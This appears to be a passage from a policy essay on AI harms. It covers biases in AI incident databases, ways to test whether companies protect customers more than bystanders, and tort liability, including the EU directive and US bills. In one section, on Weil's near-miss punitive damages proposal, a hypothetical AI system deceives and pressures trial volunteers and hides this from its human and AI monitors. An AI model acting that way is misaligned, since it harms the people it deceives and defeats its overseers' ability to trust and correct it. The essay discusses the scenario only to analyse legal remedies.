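| Malicious actors | 567 | 37.9% |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 314 | 21.0% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16.2% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13.1% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 2.8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 1.6% |

The tracker also rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury and loss of privacy, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A separate field lists the harmed parties, for example "children" or "warehouse-workers". But each rating covers the whole incident. One entry lists both the passengers and the crew of an aeroplane and has a rating of 4 for physical harm, which doesn't show whether the passengers or the crew fared worse. The tracker therefore can't be used to measure how much harm each group suffered.

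The sorting may also contain errors. The tracker now has 1,600 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges on its main page, *How is AI harming us?*, that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. On another page, it reports that the language model's classifications match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' classifications match each other.

News coverage is a bigger problem than sorting errors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and get the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the steps. If 90% of one group's cases survive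 each step, 53% reach the database. If 60% of another group's cases survive each step, only 5% do, so a harm that is equally common in both groups looks about eleven times as common in the first.

Mengesha and colleagues expect an incident database to catch a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States but miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The database is therefore most likely to omit dispersed and marginalised victims, whom a biased company would also neglect. A study that used raw incident counts to measure the harm burden would make such a company look fairer than it is.

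Slow harms are also likely to be missing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative noted in an older version of the tracker that only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Pollution from data centres such as xAI's in Memphis hardly shows up on that measure.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all the stories are in English. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named people had made 84% of the submissions.

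Trends in the number of reports are no more reliable than totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports increase with public interest in AI and decrease as journalists stop covering routine failures. Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The researchers used OpenAI's figures and web traffic to estimate that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds. The estimates count conversations rather than injuries, and they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Even so, the number of entries bears little relation to the size of the problem.

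### Concentrated severity is not bias

For each of the ten kinds of harm, Giudici and colleagues count how many of the tracker's incidents have each severity rating from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then apply versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to these counts. The result is high when most incidents share one rating and low when the ratings are spread out.

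Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, followed by damage to infrastructure and property. Malicious content scores lowest, at 0.359. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a harm is urgent, because the formula gives its maximum, 0.462, whenever every incident has the same rating, even if that rating is "negligible". Environmental harm almost reaches the maximum because nearly all the incidents in the tracker have the lowest rating for it.

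Giudici and colleagues suggest that high scores may show which harms deserve a closer look, but they warn that a high score doesn't mean greater severity, more frequent harm or more victims. The index also can't measure priority bias on its own, because bias is a relation between harm and protection, and the index has no data on what companies spent or fixed. The scores would be the same whether every company protected all victims equally or every company ignored strangers.

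### Recording who was harmed

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used data that did record who was harmed. Experts made 816 annotations of incidents, in which users and vulnerable groups appeared most often. Under human rights and civil liberties, vulnerable groups appeared 40 times and users 39 times. But the method ranks the groups by severity, so harm to a high-ranked group counts as worse regardless of what happened to it. Using this method to test for bias would be circular, because the researcher would decide in advance whose harm was serious.

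Jiao and colleagues drew on three databases to collect 1,331 incidents involving children. Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation account for 447 of them, about a third. As in Almendralejo, many of those children had probably never used the system that harmed them, but we can't tell how many because Jiao and colleagues recorded the kind of harm and not the victim's relation to the system. They recommend that future studies distinguish children who use a system from children whom it depicts, and both from caregivers and institutions. That would separate young customers from young third parties, whom, according to the economic view, companies protect less.

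Other studies suggest that this is practical. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read 499 incidents and recorded up to two kinds of victim for each. Most incidents harmed somebody other than the user. They cite an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority of victims were users. So the balance between users and non-users among victims depends heavily on which products a study includes.

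Language models can do some of this work. In *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), two models labelled the victim of each incident as an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. The models' agreement was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

To test the three claims separately, a study of priority bias would need more detailed labels showing whether each victim was the company, a customer or a third party, how well known the case was, and how much money or legal protection the victim had. It would also need the number of people affected, because one entry can describe a single death or a problem involving thousands of users. Researchers would have to count news coverage separately, since Richards and colleagues warn that the number of reports attached to an entry doesn't measure the attention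 it received.

### A worked example

Published figures allow a crude estimate of the bias. The tracker has 243 incidents of discrimination and toxicity and 24 of socioeconomic and environmental harm. In Silva and Oduro's survey of conference papers, 1,778 (2.6%) were mainly about fairness and discrimination, and 100 (0.14%) mainly about labour and data work, the Global South or decolonial perspectives. The categories match only loosely, because the 100 papers don't include research on the environment.

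There are 7.3 papers per incident for discrimination and 4.2 for socioeconomic and environmental harm. On these figures, discrimination gets 1.8 times as much research per incident. Because one category has only 24 incidents, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.6, allowing for chance alone.

That range assumes that the two kinds of incident are equally severe and equally likely to reach the database. The next table changes both assumptions.

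| An average socioeconomic or environmental incident, compared with one of discrimination | Research on discrimination per unit of harm, as a multiple of research on the other category |
|---|---|
| Equally severe, equally likely to reach the database | 1.8 |
| A fifth as severe, equally likely to reach it | 0.35 |
| Equally severe, a tenth as likely to reach it | 18 |
| Five times as severe, a tenth as likely to reach it | 88 |

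The highest answer is 250 times the lowest, and none of these assumptions is far-fetched. A tenfold gap in reporting is slightly smaller than the one in the six-step example, and a single decision to automate a workplace can affect thousands of people. The result would also reverse, with more research going to the socioeconomic and environmental category, if its average incident did less than about 57% as much harm, after allowing for missing reports.

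Even with better incident data, the comparison would still describe a research field rather than a company's choices. It would also still compare average effort, whereas priority bias is defined in terms of the next dollar spent.

### What health researchers have learned

Medical researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. They have a common unit of harm, the disability-adjusted life year, which combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compared American government funding for a range of diseases with six measures of burden. Funding had no relation to how many people had a disease or how many days they spent in hospital. It was weakly related to deaths and strongly related to disability-adjusted life years, with a correlation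 of 0.62.

So critics and defenders of the funding could each have picked a measure that supported their view of whether it matched need. But AIDS and breast cancer got generous funding, and chronic lung disease got relatively little, by all three related measures. Researchers who study AI companies should therefore choose their measure of harm before they see the spending, and trust only results that stay the same when the measure changes.

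Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014) studied 111 conditions around the world in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*. Conditions with a larger global burden had slightly fewer papers, but within each country, clinical trials followed the local burden closely. Rich countries publish far more, so their illnesses dominate the total. Something similar could happen in AI if staff in California respond sensibly to the harms they see. The people they don't see would still get less protection, but offices and testers in other countries would probably help them more than lectures about prejudice.

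Comparing two similar diseases avoids part of the measurement problem. Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are both inherited and both shorten lives, but in the United States most people with sickle cell disease are Black and most people with cystic fibrosis are white. *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research for Sickle Cell Disease and Cystic Fibrosis* (Farooq, Mogayzel and colleagues, 2020) found that yearly federal funding was $812 per patient for sickle cell disease and $2,807 for cystic fibrosis. Charitable foundations spent $102 per patient on sickle cell disease and $7,690 on cystic fibrosis. Foundation funding per patient was therefore about 75 times as high for cystic fibrosis, compared with about 3.5 times for federal funding, which suggests that the wealth and organisation of patients' families matter a great deal. The diseases also differ in how easily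 research can help, so the figures don't measure bias exactly.

### Matched reports of harm

Researchers can make a fairer comparison by creating the matched cases themselves. In a study of hiring, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50% more calls than those with names common among Black Americans.

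Researchers could run a similar experiment by sending AI companies reports of real faults that differ only in the victim. One version might describe a fake nude picture of a woman in Boston, and another a similar picture of a woman in Lagos. The researchers would record whether the company replied, passed the report to an engineer and took action. Other pairs of reports could compare victims who subscribe to the company's service with victims who don't, or victims whose cases had appeared in a newspaper with victims whose cases hadn't.

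To reliably detect a difference between a 50% response rate and a 40% one, the experiment would need nearly 400 reports for each kind of victim. False reports could take staff away from real victims, so the researchers should report real faults and get the company's consent, without telling the staff who handle reports.

This design tests the people who answer complaints, who may have no influence over research or release decisions. It also misses victims who never complain, such as the patients whom the health algorithm passed over. And once the company repairs a fault, the repair may protect everyone, so researchers would learn little from the second report in a pair. They would have to report different but comparable faults, which makes the match less exact.

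### Time from report to fix

A company's own records could show how long it takes to fix faults that harm different groups. The calculation has to include faults the company never fixed. Suppose it fixes all ten faults that affect customers in 30 days each. Of the ten that affect non-customers, it fixes five in 20 days each and never fixes the other five. An average of completed repairs would make the company look quicker to help non-customers.

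Public data rarely contain the dates this measurement needs. Allmendinger and colleagues could find when the harm began for 1,036 of 1,901 incidents, and used the date of the database entry for the other 865. Repair dates are even rarer, because companies make many changes without announcing them.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of public responses. It used a language model to identify what people did after each incident, based on one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three databases. It could classify the responses in 6,893 entries. Depending on the database, 34% to 45% of these involved courts, police or regulators, 20% to 25% involved restricting a system or its use, and 13% to 16% involved compensation or other financial and market measures. Only 3% to 4% included a denial or an open refusal to act, but the true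 share is probably higher because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

If someone added the victim's identity to these records, researchers could check whether companies compensate customers more often than strangers for similar harms. They should leave out the actions of courts and police, which don't show what a company chose to do. They should also compare incidents within one database at a time. The model detected no response in 35% of the articles from the database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but in only 5% of those from the AI Incident Database. If one database covers a group of victims better than the other, a difference between the databases could look like bias when their incidents are pooled.

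The study can't show how quickly companies acted. Popchanovska and colleagues generally used the first article linked to an entry, so they would miss a fix made a month later. Some of the responses they recorded are promises, and they did not check whether the companies kept them or whether the measures worked. Internal changes, such as retraining a model, are mostly invisible. For now, these records are better evidence of which victims get a public reaction than of which get protection.

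### Before and after a law that covers some victims

When a law makes a company pay for harm to one group but not another, researchers can compare how each group's protection changes. The Take It Down Act is a possible test because it covers fake intimate pictures but not other damaging fakes, such as a picture of an innocent person committing a crime.

Suppose that before the law took effect, platforms removed 40% of reported intimate pictures and 30% of other damaging fakes within 48 hours, and that afterwards they remove 80% and 45%, respectively. Removal rises by 40 percentage points for the victims the law covers and by 15 for the others. If both rates would have risen by the same number of points without the law, the law added 25 points.

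This design tests the economic explanation directly, since the law changes what the company pays while the victims stay much the same. But legislators often act after a scandal, and the scandal may have made companies more careful about the covered harm. The 25 points would then include the effect of publicity. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the two rates were already moving apart before the law.

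The comparison group can also be misleading, because the law may affect victims it doesn't cover. If platforms build one faster removal system for all fakes, those victims benefit too, and the comparison understates the law's effect. It overstates the effect if platforms instead move staff from other fakes to intimate pictures, since that leaves the uncovered victims worse off.

### Confidential spending records

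The most direct evidence would come from a company's decisions about which safety projects to fund. If a company approves a project it expects to prevent 2 units of harm to customers per dollar, and rejects one it expects to prevent 12 units of harm to strangers per dollar, it is treating a unit of harm to customers as at least six times as important. Researchers would need to know only what the company expected each project to achieve, not the total harm to either group.

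Companies are unlikely to publish such records because they could help competitors and people suing them. A regulator could collect the records in confidence, or let independent researchers study them and publish only the ratios. Meta's leaked documents on scam advertisements show that companies sometimes write down what a safeguard would cost and what they would pay without it.

The forecasts could still be wrong. Staff who want money for a project have a reason to exaggerate its benefits, and a company that expects an inspection might stop writing down awkward comparisons. Harms that nobody has noticed won't appear, so this method is weakest where critics of the safety agenda think the bias is worst. An inspector could partly correct for that by asking outside groups to propose projects and having independent experts estimate their benefits.

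If one project protects both customers and strangers, the inspector should count the harm it prevents for both and not split its cost between them.

### Other explanations for a gap

A company may spend little on a harm because the harm is hard to prevent. Researchers can account for this by comparing how much of each harm an extra dollar would prevent, rather than comparing budgets or numbers of papers. But a harm may be hard to prevent partly because nobody has worked on it. For example, the first hate speech classifier in a language is expensive to build, but the next improvement can be cheap. Researchers should therefore estimate what a project would achieve over several years, not just in its first months.

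Severity is harder to handle, because the tracker's ratings give only an order. A rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 2 by an unknown amount. Suppose customers suffer one incident rated 4 and strangers suffer ten rated 2. If each step on the scale doubles the harm, the strangers' total is 2.5 times the customers'. If each step multiplies the harm by ten, the customers' total is ten times the strangers'. The choice of weighting can therefore determine which group appears worse off, and a researcher who reports only one weighting hides this.

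Somebody else may already be dealing with the harm. If the police would catch most people running a scam anyway, an AI company's extra filter prevents less harm than it seems to. Researchers should count only the harm that would happen without the company's help. They also have to check that the other organization protects the group in question, because an agency that handles discrimination complaints in the United States does nothing for a job applicant in Kenya.

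Incident databases record only harms that have already happened, so they would give human extinction a harm burden of zero. For possible catastrophes, researchers would have to use expected deaths instead, and any error in the forecast would carry over into the ratio. Separate ratios for present harms and possible catastrophes would be clearer than a single figure, which would hide that uncertainty.

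### What each view predicts

Some results would fit several of the four views. For example, a quick response to a customer and a slow one to a stranger fits both the economic view and the market view. The most useful tests change one thing at a time, such as what the company pays or who chooses the measurements. The predictions below are for companies that know researchers may be watching but don't know which cases the researchers will examine.

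| Test | Economic view | Critics' view | Catastrophic-risk view | Market view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where would the next safety dollar avert the most harm? | Among victims whose harm costs the company least | Among marginalized groups, especially where nobody has measured the harm | In precautions against disasters too large for any company to pay for | Among strangers whose harm doesn't affect sales; customers' protection is already close to the right level |
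| Who gets the faster response to matched reports? | The victim who can sue, leave or bring in a regulator | The victim from the more powerful group, even if both can sue | No clear prediction for ordinary harms | The customer, or a stranger whose case customers care about |
| What happens when a law makes the company pay equally for two groups? | The gap closes if protecting each group costs the same | The gap narrows, but unmeasured harms remain | Protection against ordinary harms may even out; protection against the worst disasters changes little | Little changes for customers; strangers may gain more |
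| What happens when the people at risk choose the tests? | Little, unless the results create a cost for the company | They find serious harms that the company had missed | They find present harms, but the risk of catastrophe hardly changes | Companies fix the new faults that customers care about |
| What do confidential records show? | Rejected projects that would help outsiders but save the company little | No proposals at all for some harms to marginalized groups | Precautions against disaster that the company delays in order to keep up with rivals | Few cheap, effective projects for customers left unfunded |

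## Whether liability would correct the bias

If companies neglect the people whose harm costs them least, the obvious remedy is to make them pay for that harm. A company that had to compensate everyone in full would have an internalization rate of 1 for every group, and so no financial reason to protect one group better than another. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that lawsuits suit AI better than a pollution tax would. A tax works for carbon because each ton does about the same damage, though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, the risk a model adds is hard to estimate beforehand, but an injury can often be traced to a model afterwards.

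More liability does not necessarily reduce the bias. Suppose that customers and strangers each face a harm of 100, and a company expects to pay for 40% of the harm to customers and 2% of the harm to strangers. A legislature then doubles all damages, so the rates rise to 80% and 4%. In the earlier two-group model, the harm left to customers falls from 15.8 to 11.2, and the harm left to strangers falls from 70.7 to 50. Both groups are safer, but an extra unit of money spent protecting strangers would still avert twenty times as much harm as one spent protecting customers. The bias shrinks only if a new rule raises the strangers' rate by a larger factor than the customers' rate. Whether a rule would do that depends on why strangers' claims fail now.

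### Claims that fail before anyone pays

Many claims, like those over $20 losses to AI-written scams, fail because the loss is smaller than the cost of suing. Others fail because the victim can't show that the company was careless. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer paper, explains that a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, withholding the model from release doesn't count as one.

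Strict liability would remove this hurdle, because the company would pay even if it had been careful. But the law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims can sometimes use product liability law instead. When Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, the judge let a product claim go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claim concerned its design rather than what it expressed. The case settled before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

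Some victims can trace the cause of their harm more easily than others. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without looking inside the software. The patients whom the health algorithm passed over had no such event to point to, because the harm was not being offered a service.

Even a victim who suspects the right company generally has to show that the company more likely than not caused the injury. This rule can work against people who already live with other dangers. If a data centre's turbines cause 30 asthma attacks a year in each of two neighbourhoods, one with clean air and one surrounded by factories, victims in the second may find it harder to show that the turbines caused their attacks.

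| | Clean neighbourhood | Polluted neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from other causes | 20 | 100 |
| Attacks from the turbines | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that the turbines caused any given attack | 60% | 23% |
| Attacks the company pays for if everyone sues | 50 | 0 |

The company does the same harm in both places, but it overpays in the first and pays nothing in the second. Strict liability wouldn't help, because the victims would still have to prove what caused their attacks. If the company instead paid each victim in the polluted neighbourhood 23% of their loss, it would pay for the equivalent of 30 attacks. In 1980, California's highest court took a similar approach when it let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover damages from manufacturers according to market share, but courts have seldom extended that approach to other products.

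Some harms give the victim no legal claim. Courts usually don't compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so people delayed by the coding-agent outage would probably get nothing. Weil includes political disinformation and election interference among these harms. Companies also aren't liable for the competitive pressure they create. If Meta released a model openly, Chinese companies learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out something dangerous to stay ahead, no court would hold Meta responsible.

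The Institute for Law & AI warned US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal uses of AI. A man who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague may be liable to her, but he may have little money to pay damages. The image model's maker would pay nothing if a court decided that the man's choice, rather than the model's design, caused the harm.

### Damages that reproduce inequality

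Victims who win may get different amounts for the same injury. Much of the award in a serious case replaces lost earnings, and when the victim is a child, an expert has to predict what the child would have earned. Experts often use tables of average earnings by sex, and sometimes by race. In a 2009 survey by the National Association of Forensic Economics, 92% of members said they considered sex when projecting an injured child's wages, and 44% said they considered race.

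The law professors Ronen Avraham and Kimberly Yuracko argue in *Torts and Discrimination* (2017) that the tables also affect who gets injured. Suppose a precaution costs $15,000 and removes a 1% chance of disabling a child. If a court would award $2 million, the precaution saves the company $20,000 on average, so it is worth buying. If the tables reduce the award to $1.2 million, the precaution saves only $12,000, and the company does better to skip it. A company that can tell where victims would receive lower awards therefore has a reason to take more risks there.

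People who defend the tables reply that damages should replace what the victim would have earned, and that women and minorities earn less on average. But a prediction based on today's averages assumes that a child will face the same discrimination as earlier generations. Even if every prediction came true, the company would still have less reason to protect some children than others.

Since 2020, California has barred courts from reducing damages for lost earnings because of a victim's race, ethnicity or sex, and some other states have since restricted the practice. Courts in these states can still base damages on the victim's own salary, so a surgeon's family can recover far more than a cleaner's.

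A moderate gap in damages can also keep some victims out of court entirely. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award. Suppose two people have the same injury and the same 50% chance of winning, but one would get $600,000 and the other $360,000. A lawyer who takes a third expects to earn $100,000 from the first case and $60,000 from the second. If each case costs the lawyer $80,000 to prepare, only the first victim finds a lawyer.

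Differences between countries can be even larger. Union Carbide paid $470 million to settle claims over the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, after an American judge sent the case to the Indian courts. Exxon paid $900 million to settle civil claims by the US and Alaskan governments over the *Exxon Valdez* spill, in which nobody died. The comparison is rough because the laws and kinds of damage differed, but Union Carbide would very likely have paid more if the leak had killed thousands of people in the United States.

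### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In Shavell's example, a company that owns only 50 could cause a loss of 100. Because it would pay only half of that loss, it takes no care even if the law makes it fully liable.

Character.AI shows how a company can reach this position. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its platform. In early December it said a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, though the sale still needed a court's approval.

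The company may have assets beyond the platform's price, and that price doesn't show the total claims against it. But if $32 million were all that was left and 100 families each won $5 million, the company could pay at most 6.4% of what it owed them. Lenders with collateral would normally be paid first, so the families might get less.

The value of a company like this depends heavily on its reputation, so a scandal that brings lawsuits can destroy the value needed to compensate victims. Victims who come forward early therefore have a much better chance of being paid. Several families settled with Character.AI in January, while it was still solvent enough to make a deal. Anyone who is only now connecting an injury with the product has to compete with other creditors and meet the bankruptcy court's deadline for claims. Dispersed victims are the most likely to go unpaid because they tend to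 find out last.

A company that buys a business out of bankruptcy can usually take it over free of most old claims. Character.AI says its service will keep running under the buyer and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Selling the chats could raise money for creditors, possibly including injured users, but it would expose other users to a new risk.

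Plaintiffs can sometimes sue a richer defendant. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that Setzer's mother also sued Character.AI's founders, Google and its parent, Alphabet. But some small developers have no wealthy partner, and a wealthy company can give risky work to a contractor with few assets.

The largest AI companies could pay almost any ordinary damages award. Trout thinks developers would plausibly be liable for a large part of the damage from a catastrophe, but even the largest companies are judgment-proof at that scale, meaning they could not pay the full award.

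### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, the company should pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. Suppose an AI system recruiting for a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people, and hides this from the humans and the weaker AI system that are supposed to monitor it. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm.

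Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its overseers might have done much more harm in another job. Suppose a jury finds that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish or deter. Each participant would then get another $20 million.

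American law doesn't currently allow this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. The award in the example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts could remove the first two obstacles but that legislation is more likely to succeed. A statute would also warn companies in advance, and the penalty can change their behavior only if they expect it.

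*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the proposal would require a major change throughout tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and might still violate the constitutional right to due process. It also questions whether courts could find smaller harms that are reliably associated with catastrophic risk, and whether companies could work out from such verdicts which precautions to take. It argues for charging companies directly for the risk instead.

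Weil accepts that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but points out that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be. The jury would at least have seen how one system failed. This is a fair reply to people who favour regulation, but it doesn't make a figure like 0.2% any more reliable. A jury that chose 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that chose 2% would award $20 billion.

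The danger may also not become apparent in time. If only one in four such deployments led to a lawsuit, a company would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by four to compensate, but an $8 billion penalty is more likely to bankrupt the company, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if small warning accidents are rare.

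A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model not to deceive people in drug trials but leaving its general tendency to deceive unchanged. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests making the penalty depend heavily on whether the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

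If it worked, the proposal would protect the group that people worried about catastrophe consider most neglected. It would not help a job applicant whom a screening model unfairly ranks low, because that harm doesn't suggest a coming disaster. It could also widen the gap between victims of ordinary harms, since lawyers would compete to represent the few whose injuries looked like near misses.

### Class actions and fixed damages

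Victims with small losses need a way to combine their claims. In a class action, one lawsuit covers everyone with essentially the same complaint. If a million people each lost $20 because of the same unlawful conduct, a lawyer who took a quarter of a $20 million award would earn $5 million, which makes the case well worth bringing. Claims are much harder to combine when a chatbot has misled people in a million different conversations.

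Companies can also use their terms of service to make customers give up class actions and take disputes to private arbitration. Bystanders haven't agreed to those terms, so this is one of the few ways the law treats them better than customers.

Statutory damages also spare victims from having to prove how much they lost. American copyright law allows $750 to $30,000 for each work copied, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading books from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. At the statutory rates, a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion, which helps explain why the company settled.

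The authors were third parties, and without statutory damages many would have struggled to prove a loss much larger than the price of a book. The settlement still left out books whose copyrights weren't registered in time. An unknown illustrator who never registered a drawing can't claim statutory damages either, because copyright law reserves them for works registered promptly.

Illinois has a similar rule for faces and fingerprints. It passed its biometric privacy law in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and people worried about who would get the data. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million for using face recognition on Illinois users' photos without proper consent. About 1.6 million people got roughly $400 each, while users in neighboring Indiana, which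 had no such law, got nothing.

When Facebook shut the system down in 2021, however, it said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people worldwide. It cited wider concerns about the technology, so the Illinois law may have been only one reason. But because Facebook ran one system for everybody, a remedy for a few million people may have helped protect the rest too.

Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photos it found online, couldn't afford a comparable payment. In the settlement that a judge approved in 2025, the people suing got a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time, so victims who had objected to Clearview's business came to depend on its success to get paid. Fixed damages can make a small claim worth bringing, but the company may still be unable to pay them.

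The Constitution also limits who can recover damages in federal court. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. It held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages, because the others had suffered no concrete harm. People whom an AI model wrongly scores could face the same obstacle if they can't show that anyone used the score.

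Most of the other victims described earlier have no similar remedies. No law sets damages for each scam message a model writes or each answer it gets wrong in Hausa. OpenAI gave no compensation to the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of abuse for it, while the authors in the Anthropic case got about $3,000 a book. Publishers and authors are well organised and have had fixed damages in American law for generations, whereas the workers had no comparable law to use. How badly each group suffered has little to do with the difference. Illinois shows that a legislature can create fixed damages for people who aren't organised, although sums that far exceed the harm could also drive useful products off the market.

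### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Products already on sale stay under the older rules, though substantially modifying them later can bring them under the new directive.

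Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts gain the power to order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. This could help bystanders as well as buyers, because anyone injured by a defective product can claim. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue an importer or representative inside it.

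The directive is much less generous about which harms count.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the victim used it only for work |
| Loss or corruption of files | Yes, unless the victim used them for work at all, even if also privately |
| Money lost to an AI-written scam | No, because it is purely financial |
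| Discrimination or loss of privacy | Not on its own |
| A break-in at a company such as Hugging Face | No, because only individuals can claim |

The family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could therefore claim under the directive, but a job applicant whom a biased model rejected could not. A woman shown in a fake nude picture could claim only if she suffered a recognised psychological injury and could show the image model was defective. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

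Victims of the omitted harms have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Europe's new rules will probably raise the internalization rate most for physical injuries, which are also among the easiest harms to notice, and may not change it for discrimination.

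### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but it is unclear how far existing law reaches. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software acting on its own. Weil warned that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

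Members of Congress proposed several remedies in September and October 2026. None had become law by early December, and any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's Senate bill | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law | Introduced around October 1 |
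| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate talks | Require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Framework from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee | Address catastrophic risks | Announced on October 7 |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act, in the House | Make developers pay for harm their agents do, even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, released on October 7 |

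A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responds to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), it would cover both the developers and the operators of agents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, so a victim would still have to argue about what was reasonable.

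Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would remove that argument and is the proposal most directly concerned with bystanders. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. But the act addresses harm by AI agents, so its reach depends largely on what counts as an agent. Someone who lost $20 to an agent's mistake would still need a class action or fixed damages to make a claim worthwhile.

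*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the duty of care being negotiated in the Senate would cover only catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could conflict with the Future of Life Institute's (2026) model state bill. That bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm without requiring victims to prove a defect.

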